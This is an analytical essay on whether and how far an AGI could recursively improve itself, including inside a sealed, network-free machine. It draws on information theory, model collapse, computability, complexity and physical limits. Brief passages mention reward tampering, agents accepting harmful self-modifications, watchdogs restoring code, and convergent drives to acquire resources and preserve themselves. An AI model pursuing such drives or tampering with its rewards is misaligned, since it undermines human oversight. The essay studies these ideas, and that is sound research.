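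Leonid Levin's 1974 non-growth results apply to single objects, such as one particular file, whereas the data-processing inequality concerns averages over many possible cases. Levin's results use Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), which is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x. A million zeros have low complexity because a short loop prints them. A million random digits almost always have high complexity because no program much shorter than the digits will print them. One file holds information about another to the extent that having the first shortens the shortest program for the second. Levin showed that running a fixed program on a file cannot increase this information by more than roughly the length of the program. Random guesses can increase it, but the chance of gaining k bits this way is roughly 1 in 2ᵏ. For example, a machine that guesses ten unknown bits of a password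 will be right about once in a thousand attempts.

### Mahoney's bound on complexity

Matt Mahoney, a programmer, tried to define recursive self-improvement (RSI) so that it uses no outside help. In *Is there a model for RSI?*, a post to the advanced AI mailing list SL4, Mahoney (2008) asked for a simulation in which agents improve themselves without outside instructions or an outside fitness function that selects the best. A later message, quoted in full in *Re: A model of RSI* (Denis, 2008), adds that the agents must know their goal from the start and be able to test their own progress. By this standard, writing books on how to write books might count as self-improvement, but evolution and human education do not.

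Yampolskiy's *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI* describes Mahoney's definitions. A program has a goal if its output scores higher on a fixed scoring function the longer the program runs. An improving sequence is an endless series of programs, P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on, each improving on the one before. P₁ is recursively self-improving if each program in the series writes the next. Mahoney proved that the Kolmogorov complexity of Pₙ grows no faster than the logarithm of n.

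The program in generation n can be described by giving P₁ (the first program), the number n, and the instruction to follow the series that far. P₁ has a fixed length, and writing n takes about log₂ n bits. After a million generations, describing the newest program takes only about 20 bits more than describing the first, which is less than three letters of ordinary text. Yampolskiy infers that such a system could gain very little knowledge in practice.

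The proof assumes that each program completely determines the next, with no input and no random choices. A bare sealed machine could meet that assumption. But the bound applies to the length of a program's shortest description, not to its ability. Suppose a sealed machine trains a chess network from random moves to strong play by having it play against itself, with a fixed seed for the random-number generator. The network gains almost no Kolmogorov complexity. Its finished weights may fill gigabytes, but rerunning the training would reproduce them, so their complexity is no greater than the combined length of the rules, the training program and the seed.

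Random noise has the highest complexity but no ability. Yudkowsky makes this point in *Complexity and Intelligence* (2008), and adds that very small machines can generate whole universes. Von Neumann used the word "complication" for what a machine must have to build something better than itself. In a passage that Zhang and colleagues quote, he described it as "the potentiality to do things", which is much closer to ability than to description length. Mahoney also conceded to Denis that the definitions do not distinguish a program that rewrites itself from a simple program whose output would improve if it ran for longer.

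Yampolskiy reports a stronger but false claim, that a machine cannot output a machine more complex than itself. McCabe (2008), in *Re: Is there a model for RSI?*, quotes a counterexample by Peter de Blanc, in which a machine prints a copy of itself with the model number raised by one. Only finitely many machines are no more complex than the first, so the endless line of copies must eventually include one that is. The earliest such copy is more complex than the machine that printed it. McCabe explains that the correct theorem limits an output's complexity to that of the program plus that of its input, apart from a small constant. He also considers this theorem irrelevant to AGI, because a billion PCs take only slightly longer to describe than one PC but can do far more work.

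Yampolskiy also sketches a direct proof that deliberate self-improvement is impossible. The proof defines R as a program that cannot solve some problem. If R could rewrite itself into a version that solves the problem, then R could solve it by rewriting itself, which contradicts the definition. This works only if "can solve" covers everything a program would ever achieve, in which case a child who will learn calculus in ten years can already do it. A LessWrong discussion, *contra anton on kolmogorov complexity and recursive self-improvement*, gives the practical answer that a machine may in principle be able to simulate any successor it could build, but the successor could run much faster than the simulation.

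### Training a model on its own output

A narrower argument concerns language models that learn from text they wrote themselves. We can treat such a model as a probability distribution, Q, over possible texts. Ordinary training minimises cross-entropy, a measure of how much the training text surprises the model on average. If the text comes from the current version, Qₜ, a candidate successor Q has an expected loss of

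H(Qₜ) + D(Qₜ ‖ Q)

H(Qₜ) is the entropy of the current version, which measures how unpredictable its output is, and the candidate Q cannot change it. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much Q differs from Qₜ and is zero only if the two are identical. The best possible successor is therefore an exact copy. As Zenil stresses, a model that only imitates itself neither improves nor degrades if it has unlimited samples and perfect training.

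The result no longer applies once something selects which outputs the successor imitates. Suppose a model answers a certain kind of question correctly 30% of the time, and a reliable checker discards the wrong answers. The ideal successor then imitates only correct answers and gets every such question right. The improvement comes from the checker, because the successor imitates in the same way with or without it.

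Real data also changes the outcome. Let P be the true distribution and a(t) the share of each round's training data that comes from it. With perfect training, the next model is

Qₜ₊₁ = a(t)P + (1 − a(t))Qₜ

Subtracting P from both sides shows that each round multiplies the model's error, Qₜ − P, by 1 − a(t). The fraction of the initial error that remains after many rounds is the product of these factors. Zenil compares two schedules, both starting at round t = 0, in which the share of real data falls towards zero.

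| Rounds completed | Error left if a(t) = 1/(t+2) | Error left if a(t) = 1/(t+2)² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 75% |
| 3 | 25% | 62.5% |
| 9 | 10% | 55% |
| 99 | 1% | 50.5% |
| No limit | 0% | 50% |

When the share of real data in round t is 1/(t+2), the error shrinks toward zero. The rounds multiply it by 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, and these factors cancel to leave 1/(n+1) of the original error after n rounds. With a share of 1/(t+2)², the error never falls below half its starting value. As long as no round uses real data alone, the error shrinks to zero if and only if the shares a(t) add up to infinity. That sum can grow very slowly. Under the first schedule, a million rounds use only about 13 rounds' worth of real data.

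These calculations contradict the first version of Zenil's paper, from January 2026, which sceptics may still cite. In that version, Zenil claimed that a model must degenerate if the share of real data approaches zero, but the 1/(t+2) schedule is a counterexample. He also treated a falling share of real data as a requirement of autonomy, concluded that nobody could develop AGI in a closed box, and claimed that searching for short programs that explain the data escapes the data-processing inequality. The current version withdraws all of these claims. It says that the total influence of outside correction matters more than its share at any moment, and that an autonomous system can keep seeking evidence. It also says that not every self-training system collapses, and that program search obeys the inequality like any other computation.

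### Why diversity disappears

Actual training uses a limited number of samples, which makes pure self-imitation worse than standing still. Model collapse is the gradual loss of variety and accuracy when each generation of a model learns from the output of the last. Zenil measures variety as the probability that two random outputs differ. Suppose that each round draws N outputs from the model and that the next model reproduces their frequencies exactly. Two random draws from the new model will come from the same one of those N outputs with probability 1/N, in which case they cannot differ. Otherwise they are as likely to differ as two draws from the old model. Each round therefore multiplies the expected variety by

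1 − 1/N

With 100 samples a round, about 37% of the original variety is expected to remain after 100 rounds, and less than 1% after 500. Rare outputs usually disappear first, and an output that doesn't appear in one round can never return. Population geneticists call this process genetic drift.

The loss depends heavily on sample size. With 10,000 samples a round, about 99% of the variety should remain after 100 rounds. If the sample size starts at 100 and doubles every round, about 98% should survive indefinitely, although no machine can keep doubling it for long. The formula also assumes that each generation's output completely replaces the previous data. A sealed machine can avoid this replacement by keeping its original data on disk and mixing some into every round. Its models would then stay close to the stored data and would not have to decay, although they still would not learn facts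 missing from that data.

Jingwei Chen's *Entropy-Reservoir Bregman Projection* (2025) offers a more general theory. In each round, a system draws m samples from its model, mixes in an outside source that stays varied (an "entropy reservoir"), and refits the model to the mixture. Without the reservoir, the model's entropy tends towards a level no higher than log₂ m bits, plus an allowance for fitting errors, because m samples can contain at most m different items. The reservoir keeps the model's entropy from falling below the reservoir's share of the mixture times the reservoir's entropy, less a similar allowance. A 10% share of a source with 10 bits of entropy guarantees about 1 bit.

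Jingwei Chen's guarantee requires the reservoir's share to stay above some positive minimum. Zenil's slow schedule shows that this condition is sufficient but not necessary, at least with perfect training. More importantly, entropy measures variety, not truth. Jingwei Chen allows the reservoir to be a uniform distribution, and mixing in uniformly random text would keep a model's output varied without teaching it anything. A model can therefore avoid collapse without improving itself.

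### How computation makes stored information usable

In the information theorems, everything that follows from a machine's data counts as something the machine already knows. For example, the product of two large prime numbers determines the primes, so anyone who sees the product has all the information about them in this sense, even though finding them may take longer than anyone can wait.

Zenil illustrates the difference with a search. One of eight positions in a file holds a marked item, and each position is equally likely. Finding the item means gaining 3 bits, since 2³ = 8. Suppose a system has time to inspect four positions. Half the time it finds the item and gains all 3 bits. Otherwise it has narrowed the choice from eight positions to four, which is a gain of 1 bit. The average gain is 2 of the 3 bits. For n positions and b inspections, where b is less than n, it is

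log₂ n − ((n − b) / n) × log₂(n − b)

A system with time to inspect seven of the file's eight positions gains all 3 bits of information about where the item is, because if it has not found the item by then, the item must be in the last position. The file contains the same information however many positions the system inspects, and only the amount of computation differs. A successor that searches twice as fast can therefore learn more from the same file in the same time.

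Zenil also ran an experiment with 48 hidden rules that generate strings of 0s and 1s. The predictors were given the first 16 bits of a string and had to predict the next 64. Some of them searched for rules that fitted the 16 bits, and Zenil gradually let them consider rules with longer descriptions. Their predictions improved although the evidence stayed the same. The best of these methods averaged the predictions of every rule that fitted, and at the largest search budget it predicted 75% of the bits correctly. A small neural network trained only to predict the next bit got 54% right, barely better than guessing. The comparison favours the search methods because Zenil had also given them information from outside, a collection of 11,250 rules that included the right ones, while the network had only the 16 bits.

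These gains can compound, because a sealed machine that discovers a faster search method can use it to look for further improvements, including still faster methods. This is consistent with the data-processing inequality, since each discovery follows from information the machine already had.

### Grounding inside a box

A closed loop is an improvement process whose data, targets and evaluator all come from the system itself. Grounding is correction from something the system's current model does not determine. It can come from new data or an experiment. It can also come from fixed rules or a proof checker, both of which a sealed machine can contain.

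A proof checker provides grounding because the model's confidence doesn't affect the result. The checker rejects a proof with a false step even when the model is sure of that step. Chess provides grounding in the same way. A system may play both sides and generate every game itself, but the rules still determine who won, so self-play can teach it something that copying its own moves cannot. Even a bare sealed machine could ground its mathematics this way, provided that it doesn't change the checker after writing it.

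Simulators are less reliable. A simulator of walking robots is built on assumptions about friction and weight, and a system that trains in it will learn whatever those assumptions imply. If the friction is slightly wrong, the system may perfect a gait that fails on a real floor, and further training in the simulator would not reveal the mistake. A sealed system can, however, get trustworthy evidence about the speed of its code, because timing a program measures how it runs on the machine's real hardware.

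A second copy of the model makes a poor judge because it tends to repeat the first copy's mistakes. Using a different model may help less than expected. Zenil compared the predictions of 26 language models with those of a large set of simple rules, then examined the part of each model's predictions that no mixture of the rules could explain. These unexplained parts had a correlation of 0.47 between models in the same family and 0.29 between models in different families. The finding is tentative because Zenil chose this test after seeing the result of another. Chen and colleagues rank evaluators from formal verifiers at the top to a model's unaided opinion of itself at the bottom, and observe that demonstrated self-improvement is stronger with higher-ranked evaluators.

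Another of Zenil's experiments shows how a closed loop can seem to work well when judged only from within. For each of 48 hidden rules, a system started with eight bits of a string the rule had produced and added one bit in each of 14 cycles. In the closed loop, it added the bit predicted by the rule it currently preferred. In the other two loops, it learned the true value of a bit, at a random position in one loop and at the position where its leading candidate rules disagreed most in the other.

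| Loop | Accuracy on later bits | Hidden rules found |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | 53.8% | 1 of 48 |
| True bit, random position | 99.0% | 42 of 48 |
| True bit, most uncertain position | 100% | 48 of 48 |

All three versions agreed fully with the evidence they had accepted, so checking for consistency would not have exposed the failure. Eight bits can distinguish at most 256 cases, and there were 11,250 possible rules, so the closed loop could not reliably have found the right one however long it reasoned. The successful loops received real data that the closed loop did not. The experiment therefore confirms that a system cannot supply missing facts by reasoning alone, but it does not show how much a system could learn with only a proof checker or a simulator.

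Whether a system is autonomous is separate from whether its loop is closed. A robot chemist that plans and runs its own experiments is autonomous, but its loop is not closed, because its results depend on how the chemicals react. Engineers who repeatedly retrain a model on its own unfiltered output are running a closed loop, even though people start every round. A sealed machine with a proof checker could work for years without human help and still receive correction from the checker at every step.

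### Schaul's three conditions

Schaul (2024), in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, makes the most optimistic claim about sealed systems. Schaul, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that an agent in a closed system can master any desired capability if it meets three conditions:

- Feedback: the signals it learns from are informative enough and stay aligned with the intended goal.
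- Coverage: its experience is broad enough to include everything the goal requires.
- Capacity: it has enough memory, computing power and time.

Schaul's closed system has no inputs or outputs. It contains an agent and everything the agent learns from. An outside observer measures the agent's performance but cannot pass the results back, so the agent must rely on a substitute for those results inside the system, such as a reward function. A closed system is less strict than a closed loop because it may contain a proof checker.

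Schaul's example is an agent that tries to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers that was unproved when Schaul wrote. The system contains a proof checker, a list of theorems and conjectures, and an initially empty collection of lemmas, which are smaller results that help prove larger ones. The agent earns a point for each new proof of a statement on the list. It can also invent lemmas, and over time it may learn to invent more useful ones. The process is recursive because earlier lemmas help the agent prove later theorems.

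In mathematics, the feedback condition is fairly easy to meet, although rewarding only complete proofs gives little information about which failed attempts came close. The condition is much harder to meet elsewhere. Schaul admits that no current method of training language models gives good enough feedback for a closed system. Predicting the next word ties a model to real text, but a model can predict well without being useful, and prediction gives no guidance beyond that text. Human ratings reflect what people want, but they come from outside the system. Developers can train a reward model to imitate the ratings, but an agent may learn to exploit the reward model's errors, especially once the agent's outputs no longer resemble those that people rated.

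A boxed system cannot meet the feedback condition for facts outside the box. If the desired capability is reporting the result of a hidden coin toss, nothing inside the system can distinguish a right answer from a wrong one. Schaul's claim about "any desired capability" therefore does not conflict with the data-processing inequality, because it covers only capabilities for which the box already contains a suitable signal.

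Coverage is a separate condition because an agent with a perfect judge may still never produce the answer that the judge would accept. A system that learns from its own output can fail this condition by losing variety as it resamples. In formal mathematics, a program can achieve complete coverage by listing every possible proof in order of length, which eventually reaches every provable statement. But with 50 symbols there are 50¹⁰⁰ strings of 100 characters, more than any computer could check, so a system without good judgement about where to look is limited by capacity instead.

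Schaul mostly sets capacity aside, arguing that computing power may keep growing exponentially. That may be reasonable for a data centre that keeps getting new hardware, but not for a sealed machine with fixed hardware, where capacity may well be the first condition to fail.

To address weak feedback and narrow coverage, Schaul proposes having the agent play many "language games", which are conversations with fixed rules and a score, such as debates or negotiations. A reliable score is easier to design for one narrow game than for intelligence as a whole. A critic must still decide which games are worth playing, but Schaul argues that this task is more forgiving because the critic can judge a game after the agent has played it for a while. In a closed system, that critic is inside the box too, and its judgments may also drift away from what the observer wants.

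Schaul supports the three conditions with experience from reinforcement learning, in which agents learn from rewards, rather than with a theorem. They are best read as a list of what has to go right, because an agent that has reliable feedback on everything that matters, encounters everything it needs and has enough computing power to learn it is almost guaranteed to succeed by definition. For any particular capability, it remains an open question whether a boxed system can meet all three conditions.

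### What stays out of reach

A sealed machine cannot learn facts that its contents do not imply. It cannot find out who won an election held after it was sealed, or whether a new drug has a side effect that no existing data would predict. It may guess well, and a better reasoner will often guess better, but it cannot check its guesses.

Nor can it always tell which of several explanations is right. The numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 fit the rule 2n, but they also fit

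2n + (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)

The first rule gives 10 as the next number and the second gives 34. An intelligent machine would prefer the simpler rule, and it could work out that the fifth number would show which rule is right. If the numbers are measurements of something outside, a sealed machine cannot get the fifth one. It could design good experiments, but someone else would have to carry them out.

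An AGI could learn much of what it needs to improve itself without new information from outside. It could look for faster algorithms, prove theorems, master games, and find patterns in its stored data that nobody has noticed. AI research is also unusual among the sciences because most of its experiments run on computers, so a sealed machine with spare computing power could run them itself. To test a new training method, it could set aside part of its stored data, train one model with the old method and another with the new, and see which better predicts the part set aside. The code and data it already had would determine the result, but it would have to run the experiment to find out what the result was. A method that does better in such tests is an improvement for data like those in the box, but the machine could not test whether it would also do better on data from a world that has since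 changed.

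## Limits of computation and the claim about all environments

Even if a seed AI can improve itself on one well-equipped machine, the claim that it can do so in *all* environments is false if taken literally. Some environments would prevent self-improvement no matter how intelligent the AI was. If its code sits on a read-only chip, it cannot rewrite itself, though it could still write a successor elsewhere on the machine, unless there is no free memory. Another machine may have plenty of memory but lose power after one second, before the AI has tested a single change. On yet another, a small watchdog program may restore the original code every minute.

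Some tasks also limit how good the results can be. Computers have solved checkers, as Yampolskiy points out, so a program that already plays it perfectly can become faster but cannot get better results. Similarly, no successor can correctly predict more than half of fair coin tosses on average.

A defender could reasonably answer that nobody has such machines or tasks in mind. But mathematicians have also refuted the claim for agents with unlimited memory and computing power.

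### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems concern search methods, which try settings one at a time and get a score for each. David Wolpert and William Macready proved in 1997 that all methods that never repeat a setting do equally well after the same number of tries, when averaged over every possible assignment of scores to settings.

For example, suppose three settings, A, B and C, each score either 0 or 1, which gives eight possible assignments of scores. A simple method tries A and then B. An adaptive method starts with A, then tries B if A scored 1 and C if A scored 0. Each method finds a 1 within two tries in six of the eight assignments. Adapting to A's score gains nothing because, across all eight assignments, that score carries no information about B or C.

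A successor is another search method, so averaged over every assignment of scores to settings, it does no better than its ancestor or than trying settings at random. This result depends on giving every assignment equal weight, which is strange because almost all of them look like coin tosses. With 100 settings there are 2¹⁰⁰ assignments of 0s and 1s, and fewer than one in a million has a description shorter than 80 bits. Real engineering problems are more regular, since similar designs tend to get similar scores.

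Yampolskiy uses the theorems to argue against a blind search through all possible designs for a mind. The argument holds for that kind of search, but an AGI that understands machine learning has information to narrow its search. The theorems also measure search by the number of tries rather than by time, so a successor that makes each try in half the time still has an advantage whenever time is short.

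### Environments with traps

Marcus Hutter, an AI theorist, gave the standard example of a trap. An agent has to choose between two doors. In one world, the left door leads to the highest possible reward forever and the right door leads to none. In another, the doors are reversed. The agent gets evidence about which world it is in only after it chooses, and it can never go back. Always choosing the same door is disastrous in one of the worlds, and tossing a coin fails half the time in both. A more intelligent agent does no better, because it has no more evidence when it chooses.

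In 2015, Jan Leike and Hutter proved the much more general result that every policy is Pareto optimal over the class of all computable environments. A policy is a complete rule for choosing actions, and it is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Whatever change an agent makes to its behaviour, some contrived environment rewards the old behaviour more than the new. So if improvement meant doing no worse in any environment, no person or machine could ever improve their behaviour.

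AIXI is Hutter's idealised agent with unlimited computing power. It considers every computable environment and gives more weight to those that short programs can generate. Program length depends on the programming language, however, and with an unlucky choice of language, AIXI can follow a poor policy forever. As long as that policy keeps earning a little reward, AIXI sticks to it because it expects any deviation to end its rewards for good.

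An agent must keep exploring if it is to eventually do nearly as well as possible in every computable environment, since an action it has rarely tried might be the best one. Michael Cohen, Elliot Catt and Hutter proved in 2020 that this exploration eventually leaves the agent destroyed or incapacitated if near-perfect reward is never available in its environment.

Mistakes in self-improvement inside a computer are fairly easy to undo by comparison, because a system can save a copy, try a change and restore the copy if the change fails. Some mistakes are still permanent, such as overwriting the only good copy or using up a fixed supply of energy. A networked system can also take actions in the outside world that a backup can't undo, such as spending money. But an agent that accepts a small risk of disaster and starts with some knowledge of what is dangerous can still do well in most of the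 environments it is likely to meet, as people do.

### The claim that survives

An AGI can improve itself in an environment where it can write and run a successor, has the time and compute to test it, gets feedback that shows whether the successor is better at the tasks that matter, can recover from mistakes, and can find at least one real improvement. This claim is close to true by definition, and it guarantees only *some improvement*. It is still useful because we can check most of the conditions for a given machine, and none of them requires a network. A sealed machine with spare memory, a good test suite and inefficient starting code could meet them all.

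A guarantee that the system's evaluator never errs would also require limits on the tests and the proposals, as Moser and colleagues showed.

### Computable functions

Another objection concerns which questions a computer can answer. A yes-or-no question about numbers is computable if a single program always gives the right answer in finite time. Whether a number is prime is computable, but whether a program halts is not. Lu (2026), in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, proves that a machine cannot gain the ability to answer uncomputable questions by revising itself.

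The proof treats everything the agent can change as one state: its solver, data, training code, evaluator, improver and the interpreter that runs its code. Each revision is a computation that turns one state into the next. An ordinary fixed program can therefore carry out the whole process step by step, including every change to the agent's method of improvement, so it can decide any question the agent becomes able to decide. Lu writes C(A) for the set of questions that a program can decide when it can consult a resource A, such as a database. If every revision is computable with the help of A, the agent can decide only questions in C(A), however many times it rewrites itself.

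The theorem places no limit on speed, accuracy or the number of useful improvements. In Lu's example, an agent keeps a growing table of answers to a question that is computable but slow to work out. The range of inputs it can answer quickly grows without end, but the agent never leaves its original class.

Lu also ran a small experiment in which agents learned a hidden rule about 12-bit strings by asking a teacher for answers. Halfway through, Lu changed which strings were common. Averaged over the stages of learning, an agent that kept its old program for choosing questions could be certain of its answers for 9% of the strings it was likely to meet, while one that revised the program reached 50%. This is a large gain within a fixed class, but a simple greedy method reached 53% in about a ninth of the time, so the experiment is not evidence that self-revision beats ordinary programming.

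An agent that never stops revising its guesses can eventually be right about whether any given program halts, even though no program can decide the halting problem. It first guesses that each program runs forever, then changes that guess if it ever sees the program halt. Each guess changes at most once, but the agent never knows which of its remaining "runs forever" guesses are final.

### Would a network change the class?

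Connecting ordinary computers does not enlarge the class, since one computer with enough memory and time could do the same work. Lu shows that an outside resource E enlarges the class only if the agent could not have computed E's answers from A. A language model on a rented server, with fixed decoding rules and a time limit on each query, is computable, so consulting it leaves the class unchanged. Downloading a file doesn't change the class either, because a programmer could have included any single finite file in the program from the start.

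An infinite network could do more than a finite one. In an endless row of servers, each of which always answers "yes" or always answers "no", every server is trivial, but the pattern along the row could encode the answers to the halting problem. No real network is infinite, and nobody could arrange the row without already having those answers. A real network can supply facts and speed, which matter a lot in practice. However, Lu's theorem does not concern speed, and adding facts stored in a finite file does not change the class.

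### Does superhuman ability need a larger class?

Selmer Bringsjord, who works on logic and AI, argues that ordinary computers can never create machines that go beyond Turing's limits, so AI can never reach far-superhuman intelligence by building better AI. In *The Singularity*, a reply to critics, the philosopher David Chalmers responds that this follows only if such intelligence lies beyond those limits, and he sees no reason to think it does. If human thought is computable, then mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein all fall within Turing's limits, and nobody has shown that Einstein was near the top of the range they allow.

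Bringsjord also holds that people exceed Turing's limits, and that AI therefore cannot reach even human level. Chalmers doubts this, and adds that if natural processes in the brain exceed those limits, engineers might use similar processes in a machine. An ordinary AI might even direct the construction of such a machine by manipulating physical processes that no computer can imitate, though nobody has found such a process. The AI would need laboratory equipment, so internet access would help only by giving it a way to reach a laboratory.

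Yampolskiy reports a related argument by the computer scientist Jiří Wiedermann, who places cognitive systems in an infinite hierarchy. Wiedermann places the upper bound of human-level intelligence at a class called Σ₂, which contains questions of the form "is there an x such that, for every y, some checkable condition holds?" An example is whether a program that keeps revising its answer ever settles on one. Ordinary computers cannot decide all such questions, and Wiedermann infers that machines are unlikely to rise above the human level in this hierarchy. But an upper bound does not show that people can answer every question in Σ₂, and no person can reliably do so. Wiedermann himself expects machines to solve the same problems as people, but much faster and more reliably, which for most purposes would already count as superhuman.

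Ordinary computers have already outdone people at work that seemed to need genius. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an AI model. *Open No More* (2026), a post on *Computational Complexity*, the blog of computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, lists results that experts had long sought, including a proof of the unique games conjecture, a central claim about how hard it is to find approximate answers. The model solved under 10% of the problems it received, but it did so using only computable functions.

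### Arguments from computational hardness

A problem can be computable and still take far too long to solve. The class P contains the problems that some program solves in polynomial time, meaning a time bounded by a polynomial in the size of the input, such as n² or n³. NP contains the problems whose proposed solutions a program can check in polynomial time. The standard example in NP is 3-SAT. Its input is a list of conditions, each of which combines three variables with "or", such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true", and the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies every condition. With n variables there are 2ⁿ choices to try.

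If P does not equal NP, no program can solve every case of 3-SAT in polynomial time, however intelligent its designer. Yampolskiy concludes that some classes of problem will always have only approximate solutions, and that progress on them will come from more hardware rather than more intelligence. Suppose that improving AI software means solving problems like these, and that no method is much faster than trying all 2ⁿ combinations of n variables. A system that becomes 1,000 times faster could then handle only about 10 more variables in the same time, since 2¹⁰ is about 1,000. Each further gain would require more computation than the last, and improvement on fixed hardware would soon stall.

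"P does not equal NP" is too weak for this argument, because it would still be true if the time needed to solve NP-complete problems grew only slightly faster than every polynomial. The argument needs something like the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) defines ETH as the claim that, for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2ᶜⁿ. Researchers have used ETH to derive many other hardness results, including that finding the largest group of mutually connected points in a network also takes exponential time.

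ETH is false. OpenAI published a refutation in October 2026, and Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) followed with another. AI models found both, and both have proofs in Lean. OpenAI's algorithm even counts the solutions. Apart from a constant factor, the exponent in its running time is

n × log log n / √(log n)

instead of cn. Divided by n, this shrinks towards zero, but extremely slowly. If we ignore the constant and use logarithms to base 2, it is 0.75 per variable for a formula with 2⁶⁴ variables and still 0.31 for one with 2¹⁰²⁴.

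The refutation invalidates every argument that assumes ETH, including the argument that ETH limits self-improving software. It does not make any real computer faster at 3-SAT. The computer scientist Stefan Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility unless the formula has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. That number has more than 39,000 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80.

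A sceptic can also repair the argument with the slightly weaker assumption that 3-SAT needs time 2 to the power n⁰·⁹⁹. This would be almost as discouraging, and the new results don't contradict it. It implies that P does not equal NP, which remains open. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) includes an older draft that gives two reasons why people believe P and NP differ. Many researchers have looked for a fast algorithm for an NP-complete problem without success, and finding one would give fast algorithms for everything in NP. The draft acknowledges that neither reason is a proof. The failed searches also seemed to support ETH, so they now deserve less weight as evidence, at least for claims about exactly how hard these problems are.

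A more serious weakness is that hardness results concern the worst case and exact answers. The best practical programs for such formulas use a method called conflict-driven clause learning, which records why each attempt failed and avoids repeating the mistake. They often handle industrial formulas with a million variables, because those formulas have structure. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of the new algorithm will ever beat these programs, and writes that, apart from breaking codes, we are running out of real problems for which we would still need P to equal NP. A self-improving AI also needs only a better successor, not the best possible one, and engineers often find better training methods without solving worst-case problems.

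Faster theoretical algorithms can also be irrelevant in practice. One of OpenAI's October results is a method for multiplying n × n matrices in about n²·²⁵ steps, compared with n³ for the textbook method. Neural networks spend most of their computing time on matrix multiplication, and for matrices 10,000 wide the formulas suggest a 1,000-fold saving. But the formulas leave out constant factors, and Yampolskiy warns that these can make the theoretically faster algorithm slower in practice. Earlier record-setting algorithms for this problem had constants so large that nobody uses them.

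### Physical limits

Even perfect software has to run on something. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit must release a minimum amount of heat,

kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Nvidia's B200, an AI chip, performs roughly 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers and uses about 1,000 watts, or 4.4 × 10⁻¹³ joules for each operation. If we assume that an operation erases about 1,000 bits, the minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules, so the chip is about 150,000 times above the bound. The assumption is rough, and the true gap could easily be ten times larger or smaller.

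Chips that became 10% more efficient each round would close that gap in about 125 rounds. With a fixed supply of energy, the bound therefore prevents conventional computers from improving without limit, but it allows a long period of compounding improvement. Reversible computers, which avoid erasing bits, could in principle go below the bound, though nobody has built a practical one.

A sealed machine cannot use this headroom because it cannot make new chips, so it is limited to the much lower capacity of its own processors. One B200 can perform about 7 × 10²² operations a year, so a training run of 10²⁵ operations would take it about 140 years. Better software can reduce the number of operations a task needs, but it cannot raise the chip's maximum speed.

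The speed of light affects the networked setting most. Light travels about 15 centimetres in one tick of a 2-gigahertz processor. A signal takes at least 2,000 ticks to cross a 300-metre data centre and more than 130 million to reach the opposite side of the Earth. Computers that far apart can run separate experiments and exchange the results, but they cannot work together as closely as the chips in one rack.

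### Yampolskiy's list of obstacles

Yampolskiy starts from the position that even the possibility of recursively self-improving software "remains unproven", and he collects a long list of objections. Some rest on Rice's theorem, Löb's theorem or Mahoney's bound on complexity. Most of the others are conjectures about what might go wrong, and they vary considerably in strength.

One group of objections concerns self-understanding. A system might be too complex for its own intelligence to understand, just as a squirrel cannot understand a squirrel's brain. Yampolskiy calls this the Munchausen obstacle and suggests that it could get worse as the system grows. Chalmers answers a similar objection by pointing out that machine learning and artificial evolution can produce intelligence without complete self-knowledge. Yampolskiy also argues that a system needs all its memory to model itself, which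 leaves none for the result. Zhang and colleagues show that self-simulation is not contradictory by constructing a program that simulates its own source code inside a virtual machine, though they assume unlimited memory. Yampolskiy's argument holds for a machine whose memory is already full, but a system with some space left can study one component at a time, or run its successor and measure what it does.

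Accumulated errors are a more practical worry. Bugs that do no immediate harm are hard to detect and may build up over many generations until the system fails or misjudges its successors. If each accepted change had a 1% chance of adding a hidden bug, the chance of at least one would be 63% after 100 changes and 95% after 300. Human programmers control the same problem with tests, backups and rewrites. Whether a self-improving system would find bugs faster than it added them is an empirical question.

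Yampolskiy (2015) adds in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* that a system might have to become less intelligent for a while in order to improve later. A rule that accepts only immediate gains would then leave it stuck with a design that no small change can improve. Keeping several versions and developing some of the weaker ones can avoid this, but it requires more compute.

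Other items on the list concern motive. An agent might accept a harmful change to itself in return for a large reward, or tamper with its own reward signal instead of doing its task. In the "procrastination paradox", it puts off a useful change forever because tomorrow always seems just as good as today. That requires delay to have no downside, but an agent that improves earlier benefits for longer. These failures would show only that some agents would not improve themselves even if they were able to.

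The analogy with energy is the weakest argument. Yampolskiy suggests that intelligence is a resource like energy, so a machine cannot produce extra intelligence, just as it cannot run forever without fuel. But no known law conserves intelligence, and a program that learns chess by playing against itself gets better at chess while using ordinary electricity. Yampolskiy also cites results showing that finding the best solution to a problem can remain in the same formal class of hard problems after we have solved a closely related case. This matters for recursive self-improvement, which relies on earlier work helping with later work. But an earlier solution can still save a great deal of time or lead to a better approximation.

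Yampolskiy takes from Chalmers a possibility that is harder to dismiss. The ability to design better software may not come with the other abilities we care about, so a system could become ever better at designing software designers and little else. No theorem settles this question, and the answer may differ from one ability to another.

### The convergence theory

Yampolskiy also predicts that all self-improving systems that aim at superintelligence would eventually arrive at the same design, a practical relative of AIXI. On this theory, if intelligence has an upper limit, different systems will reach it by different routes and then shrink their code to run faster, until each finds the smallest program with that level of ability. Yampolskiy adds that their goals would converge too, since almost any system benefits from acquiring resources and preserving itself.

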